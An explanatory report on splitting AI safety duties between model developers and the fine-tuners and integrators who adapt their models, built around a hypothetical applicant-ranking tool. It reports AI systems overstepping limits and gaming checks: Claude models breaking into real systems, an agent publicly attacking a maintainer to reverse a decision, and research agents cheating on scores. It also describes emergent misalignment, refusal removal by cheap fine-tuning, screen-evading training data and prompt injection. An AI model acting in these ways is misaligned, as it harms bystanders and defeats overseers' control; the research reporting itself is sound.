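# Dividing responsibility for AI safety between model developers and the many who adapt their models

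## Who adapts frontier models, and what can each party see and change?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of data, that produces text, code or judgements. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, can afford to train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable of its time. These model developers also work on the model's alignment, which is how closely its behaviour matches what its developer and society intend, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

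Many people encounter a model only after an adapter has changed it or built a product around it. Some adapters are fine-tuners, who change a model's weights by training it further on new data. Others are integrators, who leave the weights alone and surround the model with instructions, documents, tools or software. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work, and the last person in the chain is the one affected by the output. Safety duties, such as testing a system, warning of its limits, monitoring its performance and withdrawing it when it fails, could fall on anyone in this chain except the affected person.

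A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, using a model the firm did not train. None of its staff has worked on AI safety. The employers who buy the tool are deployers, and the affected person is an applicant who may never learn that a model processed their CV.

Real chains branch more than this one. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a company that sells hospitals a tool for spotting lung cancer on X-rays and buys a voice recognition model from a second company so that doctors can dictate their comments. Chains can also be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) identifies 146 public descendants of one IBM language model, spread over five generations. Someone who uses a fifth-generation model relies on the work of several strangers as well as IBM's.

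### Five kinds of adaptation

The lightest kind of adaptation is a written instruction. The integrator writes text that the model receives before every request, such as "Rank these candidates for a warehouse manager's post by experience and qualifications, and ignore age." This doesn't change the model's weights. Version A of the applicant-ranking tool works this way, with the firm's instructions going to a model that runs on the developer's servers.

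An integrator can also attach documents and tools. Software looks up relevant passages in the documents, such as an employer's job descriptions, and gives them to the model along with the request. Tools let the model trigger actions in other software, such as searching a database, booking an interview or sending a rejection. A ranking mistake can then lead the model to email a rejection before anyone catches the error.

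In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the developer trains the model further on them, using the developer's servers. For version B, the firm uploads several thousand old applications with the recruiters' decisions. It can then use a private variant of the model, but it normally doesn't receive a copy of the weights.

Version C starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The firm downloads the model, trains it on the same past applications using rented machines, and installs the result wherever it likes. The developer cannot supervise any of this and may never hear of it. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it.

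Merging needs no new training data. The adapter combines the weights of two or more compatible open-weight models, for instance by averaging them, in the hope of getting the strengths of each. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than fine-tunes.

What each party can see, change, test and withdraw differs from one kind to the next:

| Kind of adaptation | Party | See | Change | Test | Withdraw |
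|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Developer | Instructions and traffic, as far as its terms allow | Weights, filters, usage rules | The model, but not the finished product in use | The model version, or the customer's access |
| | Adapter | Its own instructions, inputs and outputs | Instructions, settings, choice of model | The whole product, from outside the model | Its product |
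| Documents and tools | Developer | Text that passes through the model; not what a tool does afterwards | Weights, filters, usage rules | How the model handles tools in general | The model version, or the customer's access |
| | Adapter | Documents, tool permissions, logs of actions | All of these, and where a human must approve | The whole product, including its actions | A single tool or document, or the product |
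| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer | Training examples and traffic, as far as its terms allow | Weights, filters, which examples it accepts | The tuned model, before and after release | The tuned model itself |
| | Adapter | Its examples and the outputs; normally not the weights | Examples, some training settings, instructions | The tuned model, by questioning it | Its product and its use of the tuned model |
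| Fine-tuning of open weights | Developer | Only what the fine-tuner publishes | Its own later releases | The original before release; derivatives that become public | Future downloads from its own page, but not copies already out |
| | Adapter | Weights and its own examples; seldom the original training data | Anything in the model, including its refusals | Outputs and inner workings, given the skill | What it hosts, but not copies it has handed over |
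| Merging | Developers of the source models | Only what the adapter publishes | Their own later releases | Their own model; merges that become public | Future downloads from their own pages, but not copies already out |
| | Adapter | Weights of every source model; seldom the data behind them | Which models go in, and in what proportion | The merged model, which needs fresh tests | What it hosts, but not copies it has handed over |

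In the hosted cases, what the developer sees depends as much on its contract and product design as on the technology. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced a service called Private Intelligence that can carry out safety review without storing customers' content, according to the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*. Such automatic screening may stop a harmful request as it arrives, but a developer that keeps no content has no record to check when an applicant complains three months later.

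Some hosts also offer models they did not develop. Thinking Machines, an American startup, offered only open-weight models on its fine-tuning service, Tinker, when Hugging Face (2026) described it in March. Such a host can inspect the customer's examples, while the company that trained and aligned the model sees nothing.

Suppose the applicant-ranking tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, which most affects parents who stayed at home with small children. In version A, the firm can reword its instructions in an afternoon, but it cannot find out why the model behaves this way. In version B, the cause may well be the recruiters' past judgments, which are stored on the developer's servers, where nobody has a reason to read them as a hiring record. In version C, the firm holds the weights and the examples, which are most of what an investigation would need, but it probably has no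 one who could carry one out. In all three versions, only the employer knows who got an interview, and a single applicant sees only a rejection.

Brown concludes from chains like this that organisations further down need information about how the model was developed and a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. Brown also warns that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk. The table supports this for versions A and B, where the firm cannot change the underlying weights. In version C the firm lacks only the capability, and a regulator cannot fix that by ordering the developer to give more access.

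### How many adapters, how many models

Most of this activity that researchers can count is on Hugging Face, a company that runs the main public website for sharing models. The site held more than 3 million public models on 1 December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the first million took over 1,000 days to accumulate and the second only 335. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that the total grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million between January and July 2026, which works out to about 2,500 new models a day.

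Many of these derive from a few families. The largest is Qwen, which Alibaba releases with open weights. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day, with Google's models second at 82,506 derivatives. By December the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in an August statement to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's summer figure. The two probably define derivatives differently, because Hugging Face's own March count rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen.

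Many derivatives involve no new training because they are quantized copies, which store the same weights with less precision so that they run on cheaper machines. Thirteen of the IBM model's eighteen direct derivatives were quantized copies, but the mix varies between models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) recorded 845 fine-tunes, 617 sets of small add-on weights, 230 quantized copies and 25 merges of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in January 2026. Most of these derivatives were fine-tunes or add-on weights, which do involve new training.

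Very few derived models are widely used. According to figures from the summer report, cited by 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when choosing models to study for *Learning From the Best*. Their February 2026 crawl returned 2,669,509 public models. After they removed recent uploads and very small files, 967,002 remained, and only 66,909 of those had at least two "likes" from users.

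This partly helps anyone hoping to supervise adapted models. The 1.5% comes to roughly 44,000 models, which is a lot to inspect but far fewer than 3 million. However, downloads are a poor guide to harm. The firm in version C downloads a model once, and the tool it builds may then rank tens of thousands of people. A large number of downloads also doesn't prove that people are using a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes an old Meta model that a popular software package downloads automatically whenever its tests run, though hardly anyone uses the model.

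The same researchers describe a new layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage the big developers' models. Hugging Face, drawing on their work, puts independent or unaffiliated developers' share of model downloads at 39% in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Industry's share fell from around 70% to 37% over the same period. So a company that believes it is using Alibaba's model may be using a version that someone else has modified.

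### What the counts leave out

All of this evidence concerns public models on Hugging Face. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) repeats the summer report's caution that the site's activity data do not cover private deployments or use through developers' own hosted services, and do not measure overall market share. Versions A and B of the applicant-ranking tool would therefore not appear in these data, and version C would appear only if the firm published its model. Companies that fine-tune models commercially often have good reason not to publish them. Composer, the model inside the programming tool Cursor, is a fine-tune of a large Chinese open model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, and people use it as part of that product.

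Integrators are even harder to count. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a figure from Stanford University's AI Index of over 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. This gives an order of magnitude at best, since a project may be a student's exercise and a finished product may never appear on GitHub. The developers' own figures count customers. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) and added that startups, enterprises and governments build on its platform, but didn't say how many. Hugging Face's 13 million users likewise include people who only download. The number of adapters can't be determined from any of these figures and could be in the hundreds of thousands or in the millions.

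### How many derived models carry safety documentation

Safety information usually goes in the model card, a page where the uploader describes what a model is for, how it was made and where it fails. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined. Models with known relatives nearly always had one, but a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. Around 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

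A model card doesn't have to mention safety. Han and Takahashi measured how often cards do so for public fine-tunes of several popular open-weight models. They filtered the cards by keyword and then had a language model judge whether each one documented any safety-related intent or measure. Of 2,688 derivatives of four small models, 147 (5.5%) passed. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 324 of 3,353 passed, just under 10%. Even these shares make uploaders look more attentive to safety than they are, because in their notes on individual models the researchers also credit a card with a safety note when it announces that the fine-tuner has removed the model's refusals. However, a keyword filter will miss some cards that discuss safety in unusual words, and a small language model makes mistakes as a judge. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, but the error would have to be very large for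 most cards to document safety.

Broader surveys show the same pattern. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training data and 18% reported anything about bias, which an employer would want to know about in a tool that ranks applicants. Often the original developer never published this information, so even a conscientious fine-tuner cannot pass it on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

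Conditions of use also get lost as models are adapted and passed on. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues found that when uploaders put a different licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often chose one of two standard open-source licences that contain no such restrictions. Across all the model families in the study, about 15% of derivatives carried a different licence from their parent. Whatever the legal effect of the change, the next person to use the model sees the new licence and no sign of the original conditions.

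The twelve-person firm could join this chain with a credit card for version A or B, or a download for version C, and nobody would ask what its staff know about safety. The counts do not record adapters' training either, but with thousands of new models appearing every day, it is hard to believe that more than a small minority of the people behind them are specialists. The developer knows the model, the firm knows the product, the employer sees the results, and the applicant is affected by them. This raises the question of who owes which safety duty when most adapters are not specialists.

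## What does adaptation do to a model's safety, and can the damage be repaired?

A fine-tuner who starts from an aligned model inherits its refusals but may lose them in training, even when every new example is harmless.

Much of the research on this builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets of ordinary requests and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering eleven kinds of use that the two companies' policies forbid, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 31.8% of the harmful instructions got the worst rating. Before any fine-tuning, its rate was 1.8% in another of their experiments. The two experiments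 used different standing instructions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The damage was generally worse when training changed the weights in larger steps or used fewer examples at a time. A beginner might choose either setting without thinking about safety. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a fine-tuner who spot-checked a different subject could miss the problem. Someone who wants to remove the refusals needs far less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

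### Why refusals are fragile

Researchers don't agree on why harmless data does this. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or that training a model to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. According to later work surveyed by Han and Takahashi, alignment is often shallow, meaning that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to refuse, so training that changes how answers begin can undo much of the safety training.

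Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, averaged over prompts, and work out how one small training step changes the score. Part of the change is a "driving force", which depends on whether the new examples look more like the model's acceptable answers or its unacceptable ones. The rest is a "rebound force", which comes from the model's own habits. In the simplest version of the theory the rebound is

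−p Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) Σbᵢ²

where p is the chance that the answer will turn out acceptable, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next word in acceptable and unacceptable answers. When p is close to 1, the negative term dominates and a well-aligned model tends to slip back. The sum of squares is largest when the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words. If a developer has taught a model to refuse with one stock phrase, the theory therefore predicts that later training will reverse the refusals more easily. Harmless examples that resemble neither kind of answer would supply little driving force, which leaves the rebound.

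More hopefully, Huang and colleagues also used the theory to predict, and then observed, that safety training leaves a trace even after it seems to have worn off, so a model relearns safe behavior faster than it first learned it.

Another possible cause is that the fine-tuner's task and the safety training pull the weights in opposite directions. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the change to the weights that would most help the task with the change that would most help safety, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The similarity was −0.16 when all the fine-tuner's examples were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. So conflict could explain the damage from harmful data, but these experiments found none when the data was harmless. Forgetting fits that case better, because the weights can drift away from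 a safe setting even when the task doesn't directly oppose safety. None of these explanations yet lets a fine-tuner calculate how much a harmless dataset will reduce safety.

### Fine-tunes that people have posted

Qi and colleagues did their own fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi, who also counted the safety notes on model cards, tested models that other people had made and posted on Hugging Face. They hand-picked a varied set of small models from those whose cards best documented the task, training method, data and safety measures, and kept two families for their main tests. They also tested a few larger models.

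The tests used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in all. Three language models judged the open-ended answers by majority vote. The table gives the average change, in points out of 100, from the developer's aligned original to its fine-tunes. A minus sign means the fine-tunes did worse.

| Original model | Fine-tunes | Resisting harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General knowledge and reasoning |
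|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The 4.9-point loss in the first row overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because one of the eight models counted as fine-tunes is Meta's raw model, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The aligned original wasn't very safe itself, scoring only 55.8.

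These averages also hide large differences between models. One Llama fine-tune lost 14.2 points on harmful requests and another gained 6.2. Among the small Qwen models, one that its maker had trained to call software functions gained 18.5 points but lost 29.7 points on accepting harmless requests. It had become more likely to refuse in general, which a safety score alone would show as an improvement.

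These figures are not a reliable estimate of how much safety a model usually loses in fine-tuning. The researchers favoured well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most, but they also deliberately included some whose makers had removed the refusals or trained on harmful material. These choices push the average in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which has the larger effect. The measurements are also rough, since all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. The study does show that posted fine-tunes can lose a substantial amount of safety and that many don't, but a buyer can't tell which are which without testing them.

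### Narrow training, broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, adaptation can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to its new training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. When asked about topics other than programming, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

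In a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers described comparisons that strengthen the result. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason showed almost none. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment, and it mattered whether the model was deceiving someone. The misaligned model also still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model whose refusals someone has removed.

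Training data other than code can also produce the effect. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. Inside the affected models they found a pattern of activity, which they call a toxic persona, that predicts whether a model will behave this way. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, suggest why the behaviour spreads. A model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but behaving badly in general fits the training examples better and is more stable, so ordinary training tends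 to produce general bad behaviour.

How often this happens is harder to say, because results depend heavily on the model and the choice of questions. In a typical test, Africa and Mani (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026) asked a model 56 open-ended questions many times over, had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment, and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. The post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect was particularly strong in GPT-4o and that experts surveyed before publication had not expected it. A critical commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post pointed out that Betley's team got only 4–5% misaligned answers from an open-weight Qwen model, and that a follow-up paper got 6%.

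Some of that may be background noise. When Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, put similar questions to a different, smaller Qwen model with no extra training, 4.3% of its answers counted as misaligned. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on several real, harmless datasets also seemed misaligned by the usual test, but concludes from a reading of the answers that the test overestimates the effect.

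Emergent misalignment is therefore real, but not every fine-tuner should expect it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varies a lot from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts where it will appear. The applicant-ranking firm's version B learns from recruiters' past decisions. If those decisions were systematically unfair, the data would have something in common with bad medical advice, though none of these experiments used hiring records.

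### Training data that looks safe

Reading through the examples before fine-tuning helps with openly harmful data, but Clarke and colleagues found that it can fail even when every check is done well. They trained a model on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction to do so. This had little effect, and 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they mixed such examples with clean ones of the same kind, the rate rose to 15.7%.

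Oddly, clean data can make things worse, and the researchers showed the same effect with a harmless trait. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the trait could belong to either the task or the name in the first dataset, but the clean lists show the task without the trait, so the model connects the trait to the name.

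The experiments used small models and datasets that the researchers built for the purpose, and nobody knows how often this happens by accident. But the finding is a problem for anyone who checks each batch of data separately. A firm might buy examples from two suppliers, find nothing wrong with either set and still get a bad result from combining them.

Training data can also be designed to get past safety screens. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write examples that passed a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still made a small research model misaligned. This shows that passing a good screen doesn't guarantee that data is safe. But Claude could practise against the screen and needed many attempts, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tuner would come across such data. Other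 researchers are trying to predict the effects of data before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model reads the examples and flags those likely to contribute to misalignment.

### Would an adapter notice?

Most fine-tuners test whether the model has got better at the job they trained it for. Yi and colleagues' experiments show that such tests are a poor measure of safety. They fine-tuned a Google model to recognise whether a text was positive or negative, with some harmful examples mixed in. The model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, and to 53.8% when 25% were, but its accuracy on the task was almost the same (94.4% and 94.0%). Qi and colleagues also found that the models they compromised kept their ordinary abilities and did slightly better on some tasks.

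The fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested had lost general knowledge and reasoning, often by more than they had lost in safety. This decline would be a poor warning sign of lost safety, partly because the maker of a specialised tool has little reason to run a general knowledge test. The two losses also don't always occur together. The larger Llama fine-tunes lost the most general ability, yet on average they resisted harmful requests slightly better than the original.

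One safety test would not be enough either. The GPT-4o model with emergent misalignment still refused most harmful requests, so it could pass a refusal test. A test under ordinary conditions can also miss behaviour that appears only under particular ones. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the model that gave 15.7% misaligned answers did so only under the instruction that had accompanied the bad examples in training. Under a normal assistant instruction it gave 4.5%, about the same as the untrained model.

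This matters a great deal for products because a firm that fine-tunes a model for one job will usually run it with the same instructions and kind of input that it used in training. A standard safety test would then check the model under conditions that are rare in use and leave out the most common ones. The firm should at least repeat the test with its own product's instructions, which doesn't require much expertise.

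It also has to work out which failures matter. Few recruiters will ask an applicant-ranking tool how to write malware, so weaker refusals may do little harm there. Treating applicants unfairly would do much more harm, and a refusal test doesn't measure it. In a chatbot for teenagers, weaker refusals would be the more serious problem.

### Ways to prevent or repair the damage

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca and cut the rate of highly harmful answers from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%. Using 1,000 safety examples worked no better than using 250, and the adapted model remained less safe than the original.

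Emergent misalignment can seem easier to fix than it is. Wang and colleagues restored alignment by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples. However, the research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes work in which such repairs passed the standard test, but the misalignment came back under prompts that resembled the original training. A fine-tuner could therefore repair a model, see it pass the test and still release a misaligned product.

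More elaborate methods change the training itself. Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad works as follows:

1. Take a batch of the fine-tuner's examples and calculate u, the change to the weights that would most improve the task.
2. Take a batch from a small set of trusted safety examples and calculate s, the change that would keep the model's answers closest to those of the original aligned model.
3. Check whether u and s conflict, which is the case when their product u·s is negative.
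4. If they do, remove the part of u that works against safety, by replacing it with u − (u·s / |s|²)s.
5. Add s to the result, update the weights and repeat.

When 5% to 25% of the training data was harmful, this method kept the share of unsafe answers between 3.3% and 4.4%, and average task accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Whoever runs the training can use it, which means the developer in hosted fine-tuning, or a fine-tuner who has open weights and enough skill to alter the training program. The customer in version B can only hope that the developer has used it.

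SafeGrad prevents damage, so it does not help someone who has already downloaded a damaged model. It is also less clearly suited to well-meaning fine-tuners. The researchers found no conflict on harmless data, so step 4 would seldom have any effect and most of the protection would have to come from step 5. Their safety examples teach the model to handle harmful requests, and there is no reason to expect those examples to preserve other behavior, such as treating applicants fairly.

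Han and Takahashi's patch is applied after training and needs no further training. They feed harmful and harmless prompts to the developer's aligned original and record the model's internal state at the end of each prompt. Subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, that roughly represents the model's detection of something it should refuse. The patch strengthens that direction in the weights by adding λv(vᵀW) to a block of weights W. With λ at 0.2, the value used for the small models, the signal along v becomes 20% stronger. Finding the direction took a minute or two on one graphics processor, and the same patch can be applied to any fine-tune of the same original.

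The patch raised the average safety score of the eight small Llama models by 8.5 points, to above the original model's score. Anyone who holds the weights can apply the patch, including an employer that runs a purchased model on its own machines, but a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can't.

But the patch did not restore the general ability these models had lost, and three of the eight had a lower average across all four scores. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6. Some of the improvement was superficial, since the judges sometimes changed their verdict on an answer whose opening had hardly changed. The researchers used fixed test prompts and did not test the patch against attackers who adapt to it. The same technique can weaken refusals, so they plan to release the patches in stages.

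A fine-tuner without a safety team might instead hand the problem to AI agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct one fault at a time. Four agents first survey the published research. Five others then work in parallel, each proposing a method and writing it up before seeing any results. Another model checks the code for cheating, and the agent then trains the faulty model for about half an hour. A separate program scores the result on several safety benchmarks and rejects it if general ability has dropped significantly. The agents share their scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

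The system made progress on all ten faults the researchers chose, including deception, jailbreaks and social bias, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had also proposed solutions, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

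This could let small firms do alignment research. The software is open source, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. At the paper's figure of about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost just under $1,000 in model fees, plus processor rental. The user needs access to the model's weights, so the method suits version C of the applicant-ranking tool.

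The firm would still lack the judgement to decide which faults to look for and to find several good tests for each. Several tests are needed because the improvements did not generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark. The researchers started from standard open models and an early version of Claude, so nobody yet knows how well the method restores safety to a fine-tuned model that has lost it. Their check on ability covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a repair could pass it and still make the model worse at ranking applicants. Repairs can also interfere with one another. Africa and Mani found that training a model to answer consistently, which can reduce some faults, can entrench existing misalignment.

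### When the weights stay the same

An integrator doesn't change the weights, so it causes none of this damage, but its product can still be less safe than the model was in the developer's tests. Even the standing instructions affect safety. Qi and colleagues found that their untuned models' harmfulness scores differed between experiments, which they attributed to the instructions used with each dataset.

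Documents expose the model to text that neither the developer nor the integrator wrote. An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first, an attack called prompt injection. If the model obeys, the harm is harder to undo when the product can also send rejections.

A model's safety can depend heavily on the setup in which it runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left the tests connected to the real internet. The models were also running without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting signs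 that the systems were real. A correct configuration would have made the break-ins impossible, though a better-behaved model might have stopped even without one.

Combining several copies of a model can also change its behaviour. The April 2026 roundup reports an experiment in which groups of agents did better on business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model. Only the choice of model meaningfully affected the ethics. An integrator may therefore be unable to fix such a problem with better instructions, and may have to go back to the developer or choose another supplier.

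Autonomous agents can also affect people who never chose to use the product. In a post on its research from summer 2026, Anthropic describes how an autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

The firm in version A cannot use any of the three repair methods because it has no access to the weights. It can still correct its own mistakes by changing the instructions, documents and permissions, which it controls. The developer could not have tested that combination before release because the firm had not yet put it together.

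## How should a duty be split between the developer of a model and those who adapt it?

Suppose a simple test would have shown that the applicant-ranking tool marked people down for gaps in their employment, but nobody ran it. The developer, the twelve-person firm and the employer could each have run it. Lawyers and economists use several principles to decide who owes a duty like this one to test, and the duty often falls on different parties depending on the principle.

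### Principles for dividing a duty

Many proposals start from the principle that a party should answer for what it can change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI product as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable for failures in it. The firm would not be responsible for layers it cannot control, even if a document named it as owner of the finished system. In version A, the firm would answer for its instructions and the developer for the weights. In version C, the firm controls almost everything. But some failures arise from two layers together. A model might mildly favor people with unbroken careers, which does no harm until the firm instructs it to rank people by experience.

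Another principle is to divide duties by what each party knows. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for business software companies, describes the same split as in the hiring example, where the developer knows the model, the firm knows its product and the employer knows the results. Asking each party to act on what it knows makes sense, but a rule that asks for nothing more rewards companies for avoiding knowledge. A developer that keeps no record of its customers' content could say it knew nothing about the hiring tool.

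Under a third approach, whoever profits from an activity should bear the losses it causes. This is a good reason not to leave the loss with the applicant, who gained nothing from the tool. It is less helpful for choosing between the companies, because the one that profits most may not be able to prevent the harm. The developer earns fees from version A and may earn nothing from version C, even if the same fault in the original training affects both.

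Ability to pay matters because a right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money. Ordinary people may take this into account. In a survey cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a duty to prevent harm should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a developer could remove the preference for unbroken careers for $500,000, and each firm building a hiring tool on the model could correct it for $5,000. With 1,000 such firms, the developer's fix would cost $500 per tool, so the developer should have the duty, but with only ten it would cost $50,000 per tool, so the firms should. The answer therefore depends on the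 number of adapters, which is often unknown.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, consider this principle a useful starting point but show that it is hard to apply. In their example, a user relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the product could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. People will reasonably disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest.

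The principle works better for some harms than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which a developer can do more reliably than many adapters each building their own safeguard. But when a risk arises only because someone connects the model to particular tools, the adapter has to do at least part of the work.

### When two parties must both take care

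The most efficient way to prevent a harm is often for both parties to take precautions. For instance, the developer can make refusals harder to remove, and the fine-tuner can test the model after training it. But it is harder to get two parties to take precautions than to get one to do so.

Suppose a test costs the firm $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability). The firm will run the test if it must pay for all the harm, but not if it and the developer each pay half, because the test then saves the firm only $5,000. But if the firm pays for everything, the developer has no financial reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that doesn't have to pay for it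 will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

A possible solution is to set a separate standard of care for each party and make any party that falls short pay in full. Neither can then save money by relying on the other. But someone has to decide what each standard should be and, after an accident, find out who failed to meet it.

That may be impossible when many people have contributed to a result. In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this in computer systems as the problem of many hands, in which a harm may have been avoidable but no one person seems to be to blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds the same difficulty in AI supply chains, where responsibility is spread across parties that may be hard to identify. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues on an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company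 can see little of the chain. The horizon usually lies just past the companies it has contracts with.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) adds that AI supply chains aren't modular enough for people to isolate and correct a failure easily. A car maker can remove a faulty brake and send it back to the supplier. But if the hiring tool treats parents unfairly, there may be no separate part to remove, because the cause could be spread across the original training, the recruiters' old decisions and the firm's instructions.

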